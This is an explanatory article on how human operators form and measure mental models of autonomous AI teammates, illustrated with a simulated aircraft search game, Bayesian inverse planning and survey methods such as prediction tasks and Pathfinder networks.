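# Operators' Mental Models of Autonomous AI Teammates

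## What is an operator's mental model of an autonomous teammate?

An operator's mental model of an autonomous teammate is what the operator believes about a machine that works alongside them and makes some of its own decisions. The topic is part of human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together, and many of its cases come from military aviation.

In one example, a pilot steers one aircraft and works with an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself. They have four minutes to search a map together. Dots on the map mark targets, and an aircraft has to fly near a target to find out whether it is neutral or hostile. Hostile targets carry weapons, and to identify a weapon an aircraft has to enter its range and risk damage. If the pilot sets off for the north-east corner when the uncrewed aircraft was already about to go there, one of them has probably wasted the trip, so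 the pilot has to keep guessing where the other aircraft will go next.

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, built this search as a computer game and recruited students and faculty at a university, all current or former video-game players, to play the pilot. The pilot is the *operator*, the human who directs, supervises or works beside an autonomous agent during a task. The uncrewed aircraft is the *agent*, a software or robotic system that chooses its own actions within its task. An agent's *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that it uses to pick an action in each situation. In *human-machine teaming*, a human and an agent pursue a common goal and depend on each other's actions.

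Bowers and colleagues wrote their agent's policy by hand. By default, the aircraft flies to the nearest valid target. Two settings determine which targets are valid. One controls whether the aircraft looks for targets only or for weapons too, and the other controls whether it favours one quarter of the map. In automatic mode, the aircraft calculates both settings by formula from its remaining health, the number of hostile targets nearby and the spread of unknown targets across the map. The operator can also choose the settings, or take over and send the aircraft to a particular point.

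The term "mental model" was already in wide use when Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed the engineering and psychological literature in *On Looking into the Black Box* and found surprisingly few explicit definitions. They proposed their own, which became the standard reference after they published the review as an article in 1986. They defined a mental model as whatever enables a person to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what it is doing now, and predict what it will do next. A pilot with such a model of the search aircraft can say that it exists to identify targets, that it has just turned west because the nearest unknown dot lies there, and that it will carry on to the next dot after that.

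Rouse and Morris worried that their definition could be read to cover everything a person knows about a system. Research on mental models would then show only that people need some knowledge to do their jobs. They admitted that they had not fully solved this problem, but the definition does identify particular kinds of knowledge and how people use them, which is enough to test someone on. They also warned that investigators cannot observe a mental model directly and can only build a model of it. In research they cite, process-control operators explained what they would do in a situation and then did something else.

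### What the agent does and how it works

A person can predict a machine's behavior well while being quite wrong about how it works inside. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) gives the household thermostat as an example. Some of the Michigan residents interviewed held what Kempton calls the feedback theory, that the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it even. Heating engineers regard this theory as simplified but essentially correct. Others held a valve theory, that the dial works like a gas pedal and a higher setting makes the furnace put out more heat. Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans hold the valve theory.

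One of them, a well-educated man whom Kempton calls Bill, correctly expected that a moderate setting would keep the house at a steady temperature. But he thought he kept it steady by matching the heat coming in to the heat leaking out, when in fact the thermostat was turning the furnace on and off. His error shows up only in certain situations, such as when he is cold and turns the dial right up to warm the house faster. This doesn't work, because the furnace runs at one speed. Kempton thought the valve theory might serve people well from day to day. A later British study, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, also found distinct and inaccurate ideas of how home heating works.

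*Mental models*, a set of UC Irvine course notes, uses the usual names for the two kinds of knowledge, functional and structural models. A functional model covers what a device does, which is enough for everyday use. A structural model covers how the device is put together and helps when something breaks down, but it is hard to learn from use alone.

The search aircraft has the same gap between behaviour and mechanism. Suppose a pilot notices that in automatic mode it tends to head for the crowded part of the map, and concludes that it always goes where unknown targets are most numerous. That belief predicts well as long as one quarter of the map is far more crowded than the rest. But under the written rule, the aircraft favours a quarter only if it contains at least seven more unknown targets than the next most crowded one. With a lead of six, the aircraft ignores the crowding and the pilot's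 prediction may well fail, even though the pilot may have seen nothing to suggest it would.

Rouse and Morris collected evidence that learning a system's mechanism does not necessarily help operators run it. In several independent studies of process control, training in the underlying theory did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse, and scores on tests of fundamental understanding did not correlate with how well people ran the process. In two studies of mathematics teaching, students who had learned general principles were better at answering questions about mathematics, while students who had learned techniques of calculation were better at solving problems. None of these studies involved an agent that chose its own actions, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to autonomous teammates. They are still a reason not to assume that the explanatory part of a mental model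 is the more useful one.

### Situation awareness, trust and shared mental models

*Situation awareness* is knowledge of what is happening in the current task and what will happen next. It is easy to confuse with a mental model because both involve prediction. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them by how long they last. A mental model stays in long-term memory whatever the person is doing, and the person can "run" it to form an expectation. Situation awareness arises when someone applies a mental model to what they see at a particular moment.

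In the search game, a person could easily know an aircraft's current state without having a mental model of how it behaves, or the reverse. Bowers and colleagues paused the game every minute to ask pilots where each aircraft was and how much health it had left. A pilot could answer every question correctly and still not know which way the uncrewed aircraft would turn when play resumed. The programmer who wrote the aircraft's policy, arriving halfway through a round, would have an accurate mental model of it but not know where it was.

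*Trust* is an attitude, which Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) describe in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* as a willingness to accept vulnerability in the expectation of a good outcome. What people believe about an agent affects how far they trust it, but accurate beliefs need not produce more trust. A pilot who knows when the aircraft will fly into a weapon's range may therefore refuse to leave it in automatic mode. Trust can also fail to predict behaviour. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment with a route planner that proposed new paths for an uncrewed aircraft. When participants could see why the planner wanted the change, their compliance doubled and was no longer correlated with their trust. One reading is that people judge a machine's reasons when they can see them, and rely on their general trust in it only when they have nothing else to go on.

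The idea of a *shared mental model* comes from research on human teams. In the early 1990s, Converse, Salas and Cannon-Bowers proposed that people who understand their task and each other in similar ways can anticipate what their teammates will need and do, and so coordinate better. They suggested that each member has up to four models: one of the task, one of the equipment, one of their teammates (their habits, beliefs and skills), and one of how the team interacts, including who does what and who talks to whom. There is decent evidence for the idea in human teams. Andrews and colleagues describe a field study of 71 military combat teams in which similarity between members' models predicted team performance.

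Operators' mental models can be similar and still be wrong, though. For example, two operators watching the same uncrewed aircraft may both be certain that it will fly to a distant cluster of targets, when it actually flies to a single target nearby. Some researchers leave correctness out of the definition of a shared mental model, and for some purposes agreement is enough, such as when people in a corridor avoid collisions by all passing on the right. But operators' agreement doesn't change where an aircraft with a fixed policy flies, so they need a correct model to predict it.

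Andrews and colleagues hold that a human and an agent fully share a mental model only if each models the other. The pilot has a mental model of the search aircraft. The aircraft responds to the pilot's commands, but it has no model of the pilot because its rules contain nothing about the pilot's intentions.

### Beliefs about goal, target and path

An operator's beliefs about a mobile agent are mostly of three kinds, and the search game supplies a sample question for each.

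- **Its goal.** Is the aircraft now trying to identify weapons, or only targets?
- **Its choice of target.** Will it go to a distant cluster or to a single target nearby?
- **Its path.** On its way to a part of the map where the pilot has sent it, will it turn aside for targets that it passes?

An operator can answer one of these questions correctly and still get another wrong. A pilot may wrongly think that the aircraft is looking for weapons and still predict its next move, because the nearest unknown dot on the map would be the nearest valid target under either goal. The mistake shows only when the closest thing on the map is an already identified hostile target whose weapon is still unknown. The aircraft, which is looking only for targets, flies past it. An operator can also know the destination but be wrong about the route, which matters when they are trying to stay out of the way or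 cover other ground.

*Accuracy* is the share of a person's beliefs or predictions about the agent that are correct. *Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence in those beliefs matches how often they are right. A pilot who gets half the questions about the agent wrong and knows it is inaccurate but well calibrated, and will presumably monitor the aircraft. A pilot who gets half wrong but feels certain of every answer has less reason to monitor it. Researchers estimate accuracy mainly with comprehension tests, which are questions about the agent with known right answers, and prediction tasks, in which people forecast the agent's next action.

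### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Researchers disagree about whether operators should think of an autonomous aircraft as equipment or as a teammate. Lyons and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, argue for teammate. They note that a pilot trusts an autopilot to keep the aircraft stable and thinks of it as part of the controls, much like the buttons in an elevator. The same pilot would likely recoil at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a human wingman, even though the pilot's life depends on both machines. They argue that this is because the autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily check, while the drone's actions depend on conditions the pilot cannot see, and working with it requires the pilot to form beliefs about its goals and abilities. They concede that the distinction between automation and autonomy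 is partly subjective, since every machine is running an algorithm.

Other defenders use "teammate" in a similar functional sense. In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese sets out review criteria that require two or more members who depend on each other to reach a common goal. At least one must be an autonomous agent with its own role and a significant degree of agency. Seventy-six empirical studies met these criteria. A US National Academies committee took the same approach in *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*. It reasoned that a soldier's helmet or map is not a teammate because it has no interdependent capabilities of its own, whereas armed forces have long worked with dogs and other animals. The committee also said that calling a machine a teammate does not make it equal to a human in authority or responsibility.

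The committee was answering the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who thinks the teammate metaphor will mislead users about what they are getting and prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances". It granted that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being good teammates, but argued that the word at least gives designers a standard to aim at. That is a reasonable defence of using the word to guide research, though it does not address Shneiderman's concern about misleading users.

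The evidence on how calling an AI system a "teammate" affects people's view of it is recent and rather thin. *What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, 2026), published in *Human Factors*, argues that adoption of the term has outpaced evidence of its impact. In one of the paper's experiments, 505 undergraduates read about a new AI system joining their team, described to some as a "tool" and to others as a "teammate". Those who read "teammate" credited the system with more capacity to plan and pursue goals, and with more capacity to feel. Students who credited the system with more of these capacities also tended to be more accepting of it. When the researchers controlled for these perceptions, however, the "teammate" label lowered students' ratings of how useful and how easy to deal with the system would be, and their intention to interact with it. None of the students worked with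 an actual system, and the negative effect did not appear consistently across the paper's studies.

*Cracking the Case Together* (2026), a study of people solving a mystery with an AI, found that those who saw it as a teammate or colleague felt more team cohesion. But ISPR's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) reports a finding by the business professor Emma Wiles that people caught 18% fewer errors in work when told it came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot.

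The students' first reaction is perhaps the finding that tells us most about mental models. Before they had seen the system do anything, a single word changed what they believed about its ability to set and pursue goals. The defenders can accept this and keep their definition, because researchers can study interdependence as "teaming" without using that word when they introduce the machine to its operators.

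## How do people form beliefs about what an agent wants and will do?

The undergraduates who read the word "teammate" formed beliefs about a system they had never seen in action. An operator has more evidence because they can watch the agent move, but movement alone doesn't reveal a goal. An aircraft that turns north-east could be heading for any of several dots, and the pilot has to work out which one and why.

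People seem to infer what an agent wants by assuming that it acts sensibly. They look for a goal that would make its moves reasonable and expect it to keep pursuing that goal. One version of this assumption is that agents seek the most reward for the least cost, given what they believe. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe this version as a long-standing proposal about how people understand one another.

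### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Planning goes from a goal to actions: someone who wants to reach a corner of a maze, and knows where the walls are, can work out the best route. An observer has the opposite problem, since they see the route and have to recover the goal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, tells them how:

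P(goal | moves, map) ∝ P(moves | goal, map) × P(goal | map)

The left side is the probability that the agent has a certain goal, given its moves and the map. The right side has two terms. The *likelihood*, P(moves | goal, map), is how probable those moves would be if the agent had that goal. The *prior*, P(goal | map), is how probable the observer thought the goal was before the agent moved. The observer multiplies the two for every goal they can think of, then scales the results to add up to one (∝ means "is proportional to").

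To calculate the likelihood, the observer needs some idea of how reliably the agent pursues its goals. Baker and colleagues penalized every step until the agent reached its goal, which makes the shortest path the best plan. Their agent usually takes the best step but sometimes strays, and it strays less often when a parameter called β is higher. One odd step is therefore strong evidence of some other goal when β is high, but weak evidence when β is low.

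A prediction then takes one more calculation. For each goal, the observer asks what the agent would do next if it had that goal, and averages the answers according to how probable each goal now is:

P(next move | past moves) = Σ P(next move | goal) × P(goal | past moves)

The researchers compared this model with people's judgments in three small experiments at MIT. In one, 16 people watched a dot cross a maze with three goals, A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. While the dot's path was close to the shortest route to both A and B, people rated the two about equally likely. A single step towards one of them removed most of the uncertainty. People also considered routes the dot could have taken but didn't. If a gap in a wall offered a shortcut to B and the dot went around the wall instead, people thought B less likely even before the dot turned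 either way.

The version of the model that let goals change along the way had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A much cruder rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96. The crude rule did badly mainly when the latest steps were ambiguous but the earlier path was clear. For long stretches, a busy pilot might be able to infer the aircraft's goal from its current heading alone.

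In another experiment, 23 people saw complete journeys and then predicted the path from a new starting point. When the dot had detoured through the same spot from several places, people expected it to pass through that spot again. A version of the model with subgoals matched their predictions closely (0.96), while a version that allowed only a single final destination did not match them at all (−0.03). So no one version fitted all the experiments. The formula seems to describe well how people weigh goals against each other, but it does not specify which goals they will consider.

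There are two reasons to be careful in applying this to operators. Baker and colleagues told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, so nobody had to decide whether the dots had goals. This may matter less because they also cite experiments in which infants under a year old expected even simple moving shapes to take efficient routes. More importantly, the correlations measure how closely the model matched people's judgments, not how often those judgments were right, so an operator can follow the formula exactly and still form a false belief.

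### A worked example

Suppose a pilot in the search game thinks the uncrewed aircraft flies either to the nearest target or to the densest cluster. The pilot considers the two rules equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. The pilot also assumes that the aircraft follows its rule, whichever it is, nine times out of ten, and that it has only two places to go at each turn.

For the first five moves, the nearest dot is also in the densest cluster, and the aircraft flies there every time. Each move has a probability of 0.9 under either rule, so the sequence has a probability of about 0.59 under either rule, and the odds are still 1 to 1. The pilot has learned nothing about which rule is true, but a pilot who already favoured the cluster rule may feel that every move confirmed it.

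On the sixth move there is a single dot nearby and a cluster far away, and the aircraft takes the single dot. This choice has a probability of 0.9 under the nearest-target rule and 0.1 under the cluster rule. The odds rise to 9 to 1 in favor of the nearest-target rule, which makes it 90% likely. Another such move would raise the odds to 81 to 1, or almost 99%.

After the sixth move, the aircraft has an 82% chance of choosing the nearer dot if it faces the same choice again. This is the sum of 0.9 × 0.9 from the nearest-target rule and 0.1 × 0.1 from the cluster rule. It is lower than the pilot's 90% confidence in the nearest-target rule because an aircraft that follows the rule sometimes strays from it.

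How quickly the pilot learns which rule the aircraft follows depends on the pilot's assumptions. A pilot who started out 80% sure of the cluster rule would be only 69% sure of the nearest-target rule after the sixth move. A pilot who thought the aircraft followed its rule only six times in ten would need to see six moves in a row that favored the same rule to pass odds of 9 to 1. In every case, the pilot can tell the two rules apart only from moves on which they disagree, no matter how many hours the pilot watches.

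### Why a threshold can stay hidden

The policy Bowers and colleagues wrote is harder to discover than either of these rules, because in automatic mode the aircraft breaks the nearest-target rule only when one quarter of the map has a lead of seven unknown targets.

The threshold rule and the plain nearest-target rule produce different moves only if one quarter leads by seven or more unknown targets and the nearest target lies outside it. Otherwise they produce the same move, so the likelihoods are equal and the odds don't change. The threshold doesn't operate if the pilot has chosen the search area by hand, and no quarter can lead by seven once fewer than seven unknown targets are left on the map. A pilot could easily watch the aircraft closely for a whole four-minute round without seeing a move that revealed the threshold.

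The exact threshold is even harder to find. A threshold of seven leads to different behavior than a threshold of six only when the lead is exactly six, and than a threshold of eight only when the lead is exactly seven. Even then, the behavior differs only if the nearest target is outside the crowded quarter. To work out the threshold, the pilot would have to count the unknown dots in all four quarters while flying another aircraft.

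Even if the aircraft makes a revealing move, leaving a nearby dot to cross the map, the pilot may not work out why. Bayes' rule only redistributes belief among explanations the observer has thought of, and few people would think of "seven more than the next quarter". In the maze experiments, people who saw an unexpected turn quickly changed their guess about the goal. A pilot might likewise decide that the aircraft had changed goals, or that it was unreliable. Either explanation would account for the move, but neither would help the pilot predict when it will happen again.

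### Where starting assumptions come from

If operators often learn so little from watching an agent, their prior beliefs about it matter a great deal. One likely source of those beliefs is the operator's own habits. Baker and colleagues propose that people infer others' goals with the same mental processes they use to plan their own actions. If so, operators would naturally start by assuming that the agent will do what they would do in its place. This could mislead a cautious pilot in the search game, because the researchers made the uncrewed aircraft more resistant to weapon damage than the pilot's. A risk that would be foolish for the pilot may therefore be sensible for the agent.

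People also bring general beliefs about AI. For example, some players of the search game with no background in AI assumed that all machine-learning systems keep learning as they run. Someone who applied that belief to the search aircraft would expect it to learn from corrections, but it follows hand-written rules and cannot do so.

Operators' beliefs about an agent may also depend on whether they see it as a tool or as something like a colleague. Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022) tried to shift this perception in *Trust in the Danger Zone*. They had 118 psychology students play a soldier scouting a convoy's route through a simulated city. At each of 24 scenes, an unseen robot sent a text message judging the area safe or threatening. For half of the students, the robot cited physical evidence, such as traces of chemicals or the outline of a weapon on an X-ray. For the other half, it cited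 people's emotions and intentions, which it inferred from cues such as breathing and posture. The researchers expected the physical messages to suggest an advanced tool and the psychological ones a human-like teammate.

Students trusted the robot much more when its verdict matched the visible danger in the scene (about 4 out of 5 on average) than when it didn't (about 2.5). The type of message made no overall difference to their trust.

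The messages did affect which students trusted the robot more. Before the task, students had filled in a questionnaire about security robots. Among those who then received psychological messages, students who had expressed more confidence in robots' psychological judgments tended to trust this robot more (a correlation of 0.42). Those who received physical messages showed no such tendency (−0.10). One interpretation is that a description of a machine affects which of a person's existing beliefs they apply to it.

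However, this is fairly weak evidence about mental models. The messages only modestly increased how much students thought the robot was making psychological judgments, from 2.81 to 3.24 on a five-point scale. The students were novices who never learned whether the robot had been right and never had to predict what it would do. People who see an agent as a colleague may predict its behaviour differently from people who see it as a tool, but Lin and colleagues measured students' trust, not their predictions.

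### Which rules can people discover by watching?

The largest relevant experiment concerns social media feeds, not robots or aircraft. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) asked when people can work out an algorithm's rule from its output alone. They proposed that an algorithm is unpredictable if it fails any one of three criteria.

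| Criterion | What it requires | A ranking rule that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea behind the rule comes readily to mind | Rank posts by commas as a share of all punctuation |
| Compact | The rule amounts to a single concept | Put good writing first or bad writing first, depending on whether a post has more likes than the median |
| Aligned | The algorithm applies the concept as the person would | Rank by likes, but swap some posts at random |

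The researchers recruited 1,250 people online in the United States and assigned each to one of 25 ranking algorithms, with about 50 people per algorithm. Participants first studied a feed of 12 political posts, six that their algorithm ranked high and six that it ranked low, and could add more posts. The researchers did not tell them how the algorithm ranked posts. Participants then answered ten practice questions with feedback and 30 test questions without it. Each question showed two new posts and asked which one the algorithm would rank higher, so the *chance level*, the average score from guessing, was 50%.

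On the five algorithms that met all three criteria, people answered 85% of the questions correctly. On the other 20, they answered 54% correctly, barely better than guessing. People's accuracy was 79.6% on the least predictable of the five and 61.6% on the most predictable of the other 20. Computational complexity did not explain the difference, since people could predict a rule that used a large language model to score writing quality but not one that only counted first-person pronouns.

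Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described their algorithm's rule correctly or nearly so, and 125 of those had one of the five predictable algorithms. People who got the rule completely right went on to score 97.5%, so finding the rule was harder than applying it. Those who didn't find it tended to assume something familiar. Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and other signs of engagement, 44% thought it used them. When a practice question disproved their first idea, others added more features to it without saying how the features combined. Hardly any evidence could refute the resulting belief, but it was also not much use for prediction.

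About 8% of participants scored 80% or more on their predictions while holding a belief that had little or nothing to do with their actual algorithm. One woman put the shorter post on top and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm ranked posts by a formula combining likes, retweets and views. Many people whose feed ranked posts by likes alone thought that retweets and views counted too. On the posts in the experiment, ranking by retweets or by views gave exactly the same answers as ranking by likes, so they saw nothing that could have corrected this belief.

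An earlier version of the study shows how fragile this kind of success is. Participants did better than chance at predicting a rule that divided likes by views, although the theory had classed it as unpredictable. Popowski and colleagues found that many participants were using other features that happened to correlate with the ratio. When the researchers chose posts without those correlations, accuracy fell. They later dropped that rule and ran the larger study with a new set of rules.

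Part of the theory is true almost by definition, because if an algorithm applies a concept just as a person would, a person who has found the concept will predict the algorithm's choices. It is more informative that people found such concepts after seeing so few examples, and that those who missed any one criterion lost nearly all of their advantage over guessing. The test also made prediction easier by pairing a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth in each question. This is like asking a pilot only about choices where one target is far closer than the other.

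### From feeds to moving agents

The theory would predict that people quickly learn that the search aircraft "flies to the nearest target", because this rule fits the three criteria. The idea is familiar, it is a single concept, and the pilot can usually judge distance on the map as well as the aircraft can. The seven-target threshold is exact, but it is unfamiliar and combines two different rules, much like the feeds that reversed their ranking at the median number of likes. People scored no better than about 60% on those feeds. A pilot might therefore predict most of the aircraft's moves correctly but still be wrong whenever the threshold applies. A policy that the agent has learned for itself could be even harder to predict, since nobody built it around a concept that people already have.

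Other differences could change the results in either direction. An aircraft's path gives continuous evidence of where it is going, while a feed shows only the finished ranking. But Popowski's participants only had to study the feed, whereas an operator has another job at the same time. The operator's own actions also change what the agent does next. For example, each target that the pilot identifies is one fewer for the aircraft to visit.

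Operators also have to act on their beliefs, often by moving. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) describes an online experiment in which 102 people steered a marker across a grid past a virtual robot. The researchers told them beforehand whether the robot would stand still, move at random, head for a fixed place or chase them, and checked that they had understood. From the participants' steps alone, a version of the Bayesian calculation recovered some information about which kind of robot they believed they were passing, though the inference was noisy. A wrong belief about how an agent will move can therefore make an operator less efficient before anyone asks them for a prediction, for instance by leading them to take a long way round a robot that was never going to move.

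## How are these mental models measured?

Brooks and Szafir inferred what people believed about a robot from how those people steered around it. Most researchers ask people instead, using very different methods. In a workshop proposal, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, sort these methods into four families. In the first, people answer questions in interviews and questionnaires. In the second, they think aloud during a task or explain the system as if they were teaching it. In the third, they make judgments that researchers can score, such as predictions. In the fourth, they make something, such as a drawing or sorted piles of cards.

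These methods measure different things. Asking a pilot to draw how an aircraft works treats a mental model as a set of parts and connections, while asking where the aircraft will go next treats it as an ability to predict. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI systems and found that researchers' choice of method depended more on the type of system and the customs of their field than on any theory of what a mental model is. Sanchez and colleagues think these differences in method make results hard to compare.

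The review also found that some studies tested how well people understood one particular system, while others collected lay theories about a whole class of systems. Only studies of a particular system can show whether an operator's beliefs are correct, because a class of systems has no single policy to score the answers against.

### Scenario questions and prediction tasks

A scenario question describes a situation and asks what the agent would do in it. Suppose a question shows the search aircraft in automatic mode, with nine unknown targets in the north-west quarter, three in each of the others, and the nearest target in the north-east. The north-west leads by six targets, so the aircraft takes the nearest target. A second question adds one unknown target in the north-west, which raises the lead to seven, so the aircraft heads north-west instead.

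A pilot who knows the threshold gets both questions right. A pilot who thinks the aircraft always takes the nearest target gets one right, and so does a pilot who thinks it always goes to the most crowded quarter. These two pilots each score 50%, the average for random guessing, although they hold definite beliefs and would make opposite mistakes in flight. The total score doesn't show these differences, so researchers need to look at which questions each person got wrong.

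Scenario questions can cover situations that may never come up in a four-minute round. But a pilot who answers correctly on paper, with time to count the dots, might not notice the same situation in flight.

A prediction task comes closer to those conditions. The researcher pauses a live or recorded mission, asks what the agent will do next, and then lets it continue. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a guide to evaluating AI systems that explain themselves, recommends prediction as a quick method but warns that researchers need a clear reason for the cases they choose. That choice can determine the result. If the nearest-target rule and the aircraft's real policy differ on one move in 20, a pilot who believes the aircraft follows the rule will predict 95% of ordinary moves correctly, but will get every question wrong if the researcher asks only about moves where the two differ.

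Prediction tasks also don't show the reasons behind a person's answer. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would sort graphs into two classes. A highlighted region on each graph showed, with varying accuracy, which part the AI had used. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without it. The graphs were artificial, so participants couldn't rely on knowledge of the subject. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Popowski and colleagues found the same thing with social media feeds, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to one task. *Metrics for Explainable AI* recommends asking people to justify each prediction and say how confident they are in it.

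### Descriptions and interviews

A participant's description of a system in their own words can reveal a false belief, even if that belief leads to correct predictions. Researchers can score the description by breaking an expert's account into separate statements and counting how many of them the participant includes. *Metrics for Explainable AI* does this with a short explanation of a car's cruise control, which contains ten concepts, seven relations and six complete statements, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed.

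This count measures how complete a description is, but false statements don't lower it unless the scoring rubric deducts marks for them. It also favours people who write at length. A pilot who leaves something out because it seems too obvious to mention gets the same score as one who doesn't know it.

People who describe a system well may still predict its behavior badly. The guide cites an experiment by St.-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior better. It also cites Berry and Broadbent, who found that people can perform well without good understanding. Process-control researchers in Rouse and Morris's review found the same. The guide therefore recommends using more than one method.

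Interviews are best at finding beliefs the researcher never thought to ask about. For instance, some search-game players believed that machine-learning systems never stop learning, which a quiz about targets might have missed. But the results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, and transcripts take a long time to analyse. Rouse and Morris also noted that people don't always do what they say they would.

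Researchers can use interviews to decide what to ask a larger group. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* did roughly this with a word-guessing game. Some people thought aloud while they played with an AI partner, and the researchers looked for common themes in what they said. A larger group then played online and answered a survey about the partner.

### Annotating beliefs action by action

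An interview after a mission gives a general account of what someone believed, but those beliefs may have changed several times during the mission. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to record them at every step. They had 25 pairs of people copy a route from one map to another. One person, the Guide, could see the route and sent text messages to the Follower, who used them to draw it on a map that showed only the landmarks.

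The researchers interrupted each pair when the drawing was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Participants spent 10 to 20 seconds saying aloud what they thought the team's goal was, what their partner intended and why they were acting as they were. After the task, they reviewed each of their actions, with a screenshot and their nearest spoken answer as reminders. For each action, they explained their reasoning and answered four multiple-choice questions. The resulting dataset, ALMANAC, covers 2,987 actions.

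People may invent reasons afterwards, so Chen and colleagues compared the later annotations with what participants had said during the task. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the spoken answers scored 0.43 against the same person's later explanations and 0.33 against other people's explanations from the same stage. The annotations therefore preserve some of what each person was thinking at the time, though a gap of 0.10 is not large. Participants also had their earlier answers in front of them as reminders, which could account for part of the gap.

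The dataset shows how beliefs change during a task, which a quiz at the end cannot do, but it contains no autonomous agents, since both partners were human. The question about the partner's intent mainly covered whether the partner had understood, not what the partner would do next. People chose "understood the situation; on the same page" for about 60% of actions in an average session. The finished drawings scored only 0.66 for accuracy, where 1 means every part lay on the true route. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that people's sense of agreement may not be a good guide to whether they actually agreed.

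If the annotations capture the beliefs behind people's actions, they should help predict what people do next. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving language models the record of a session and asking them to predict the type of the Follower's next action. With the Follower's annotated beliefs added, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 56% to 58% when the Guide could see the drawing, and from 59% to 61% when the Guide could not. Either the annotations add little to what the record already contains, or the model used them poorly.

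A researcher could adapt the method to the search game by replaying a round and asking the pilot, at each turn, where they had expected the aircraft to go. These questions would have right answers, unlike ALMANAC's. But the pilot would already have seen what the aircraft did and might misremember having expected it.

### Relatedness ratings and Pathfinder networks

Some researchers ask people to rate how closely each pair of concepts in a list is related, rather than asking for explanations. They then use the ratings to map how each person organises the subject. One such map, a *Pathfinder network*, shows concepts as points, with lines between the most closely related ones.

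In *Pathfinder Networks for Measuring Operator Mental Model Structure*, Politowicz, Sato and colleagues (2022) studied people's understanding of an autopilot using eight concepts, including "collision avoidance", "heading change" and "encounter angle" (the angle at which another aircraft approaches). Each concept in turn appeared at the centre of concentric circles on a screen, and participants moved the other seven closer to it or further away. Each of the 28 pairs therefore received two ratings, which the researchers averaged.

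At the start, every pair has a link whose length represents how unrelated the two concepts seem to the person. The procedure then removes any link for which there is a better indirect route. It calculates the length of a route from the lengths of its links, w₁ to wₖ:

W = (w₁ʳ + w₂ʳ + … + wₖʳ)^(1/r)

When r is 1, this is the ordinary sum. Researchers usually set r to infinity, which makes W the length of the longest link on the route. Suppose a student's ratings give a distance of 1 between "collision avoidance" and "heading change", 2 between "collision avoidance" and "encounter angle", and 4 between "heading change" and "encounter angle". The longest link on the route from "heading change" to "encounter angle" through "collision avoidance" is 2. This is shorter than the direct link of 4, so the procedure deletes the direct link. In the student's network, "collision avoidance" then connects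 the other two concepts.

To compare two networks, researchers count the links they have in common:

similarity = X / (T − X)

X is the number of shared links, and T is the sum of the two networks' link counts. T includes each shared link twice, so T − X is the number of distinct links. If a student's network has six links, the reference network has five, and they share three, the similarity is 3 / (11 − 3), or about 0.38. Scores range from 0 for networks with no shared links to 1 for identical networks.

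A separate score, *coherence*, measures how consistent a person's ratings are with each other. Someone who rates A as close to B and B as close to C should also rate A as fairly close to C. Coherence runs from −1 to 1, and a value below 0.15 may mean the person doesn't understand the concepts well enough for the network to be worth analysing.

There is some evidence that these ratings are useful. Politowicz and colleagues cite a study in which Rowe and Cooke compared four ways to measure people's mental models of a system they had to troubleshoot. Relatedness ratings predicted troubleshooting performance, as did an interview in which people listed the system's parts and connections from memory. But a link in the network shows only that a person considers two concepts related, not how. A pilot who thinks a steep encounter angle makes collision avoidance fail could produce the same network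 as one who thinks it makes collision avoidance work better.

### Two methods used on one autopilot

Politowicz and colleagues compared these networks with an ordinary test. Forty-eight undergraduates spent about four minutes reading 13 slides about a fictitious autopilot. The first ten slides were the same for everyone. In the last three, the "advanced" group read that the autopilot could change speed, and that an intruding aircraft's colour and encounter angle could cause collision avoidance to fail. The "basic" group read background material, such as the economics of new forms of air transport. The students then rated the eight concepts and answered ten true/false questions, four of them about material that only the advanced group had seen.

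The researchers also drew an "expected" network from the content of the advanced slides. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the extra slides had no effect. The researchers counted values below 0.05 as significant.

| Measure | Basic group | Advanced group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of ten | 5.33 | 6.33 | 0.035 |
| Links shared with the expected network | 4.42 | 5.21 | 0.031 |
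| Similarity to the expected network | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.087 |
| Similarity to others in the same group | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| Coherence | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.238 |
| Students with coherence of 0.15 or more | 58.3% | 79.2% | 0.119 |

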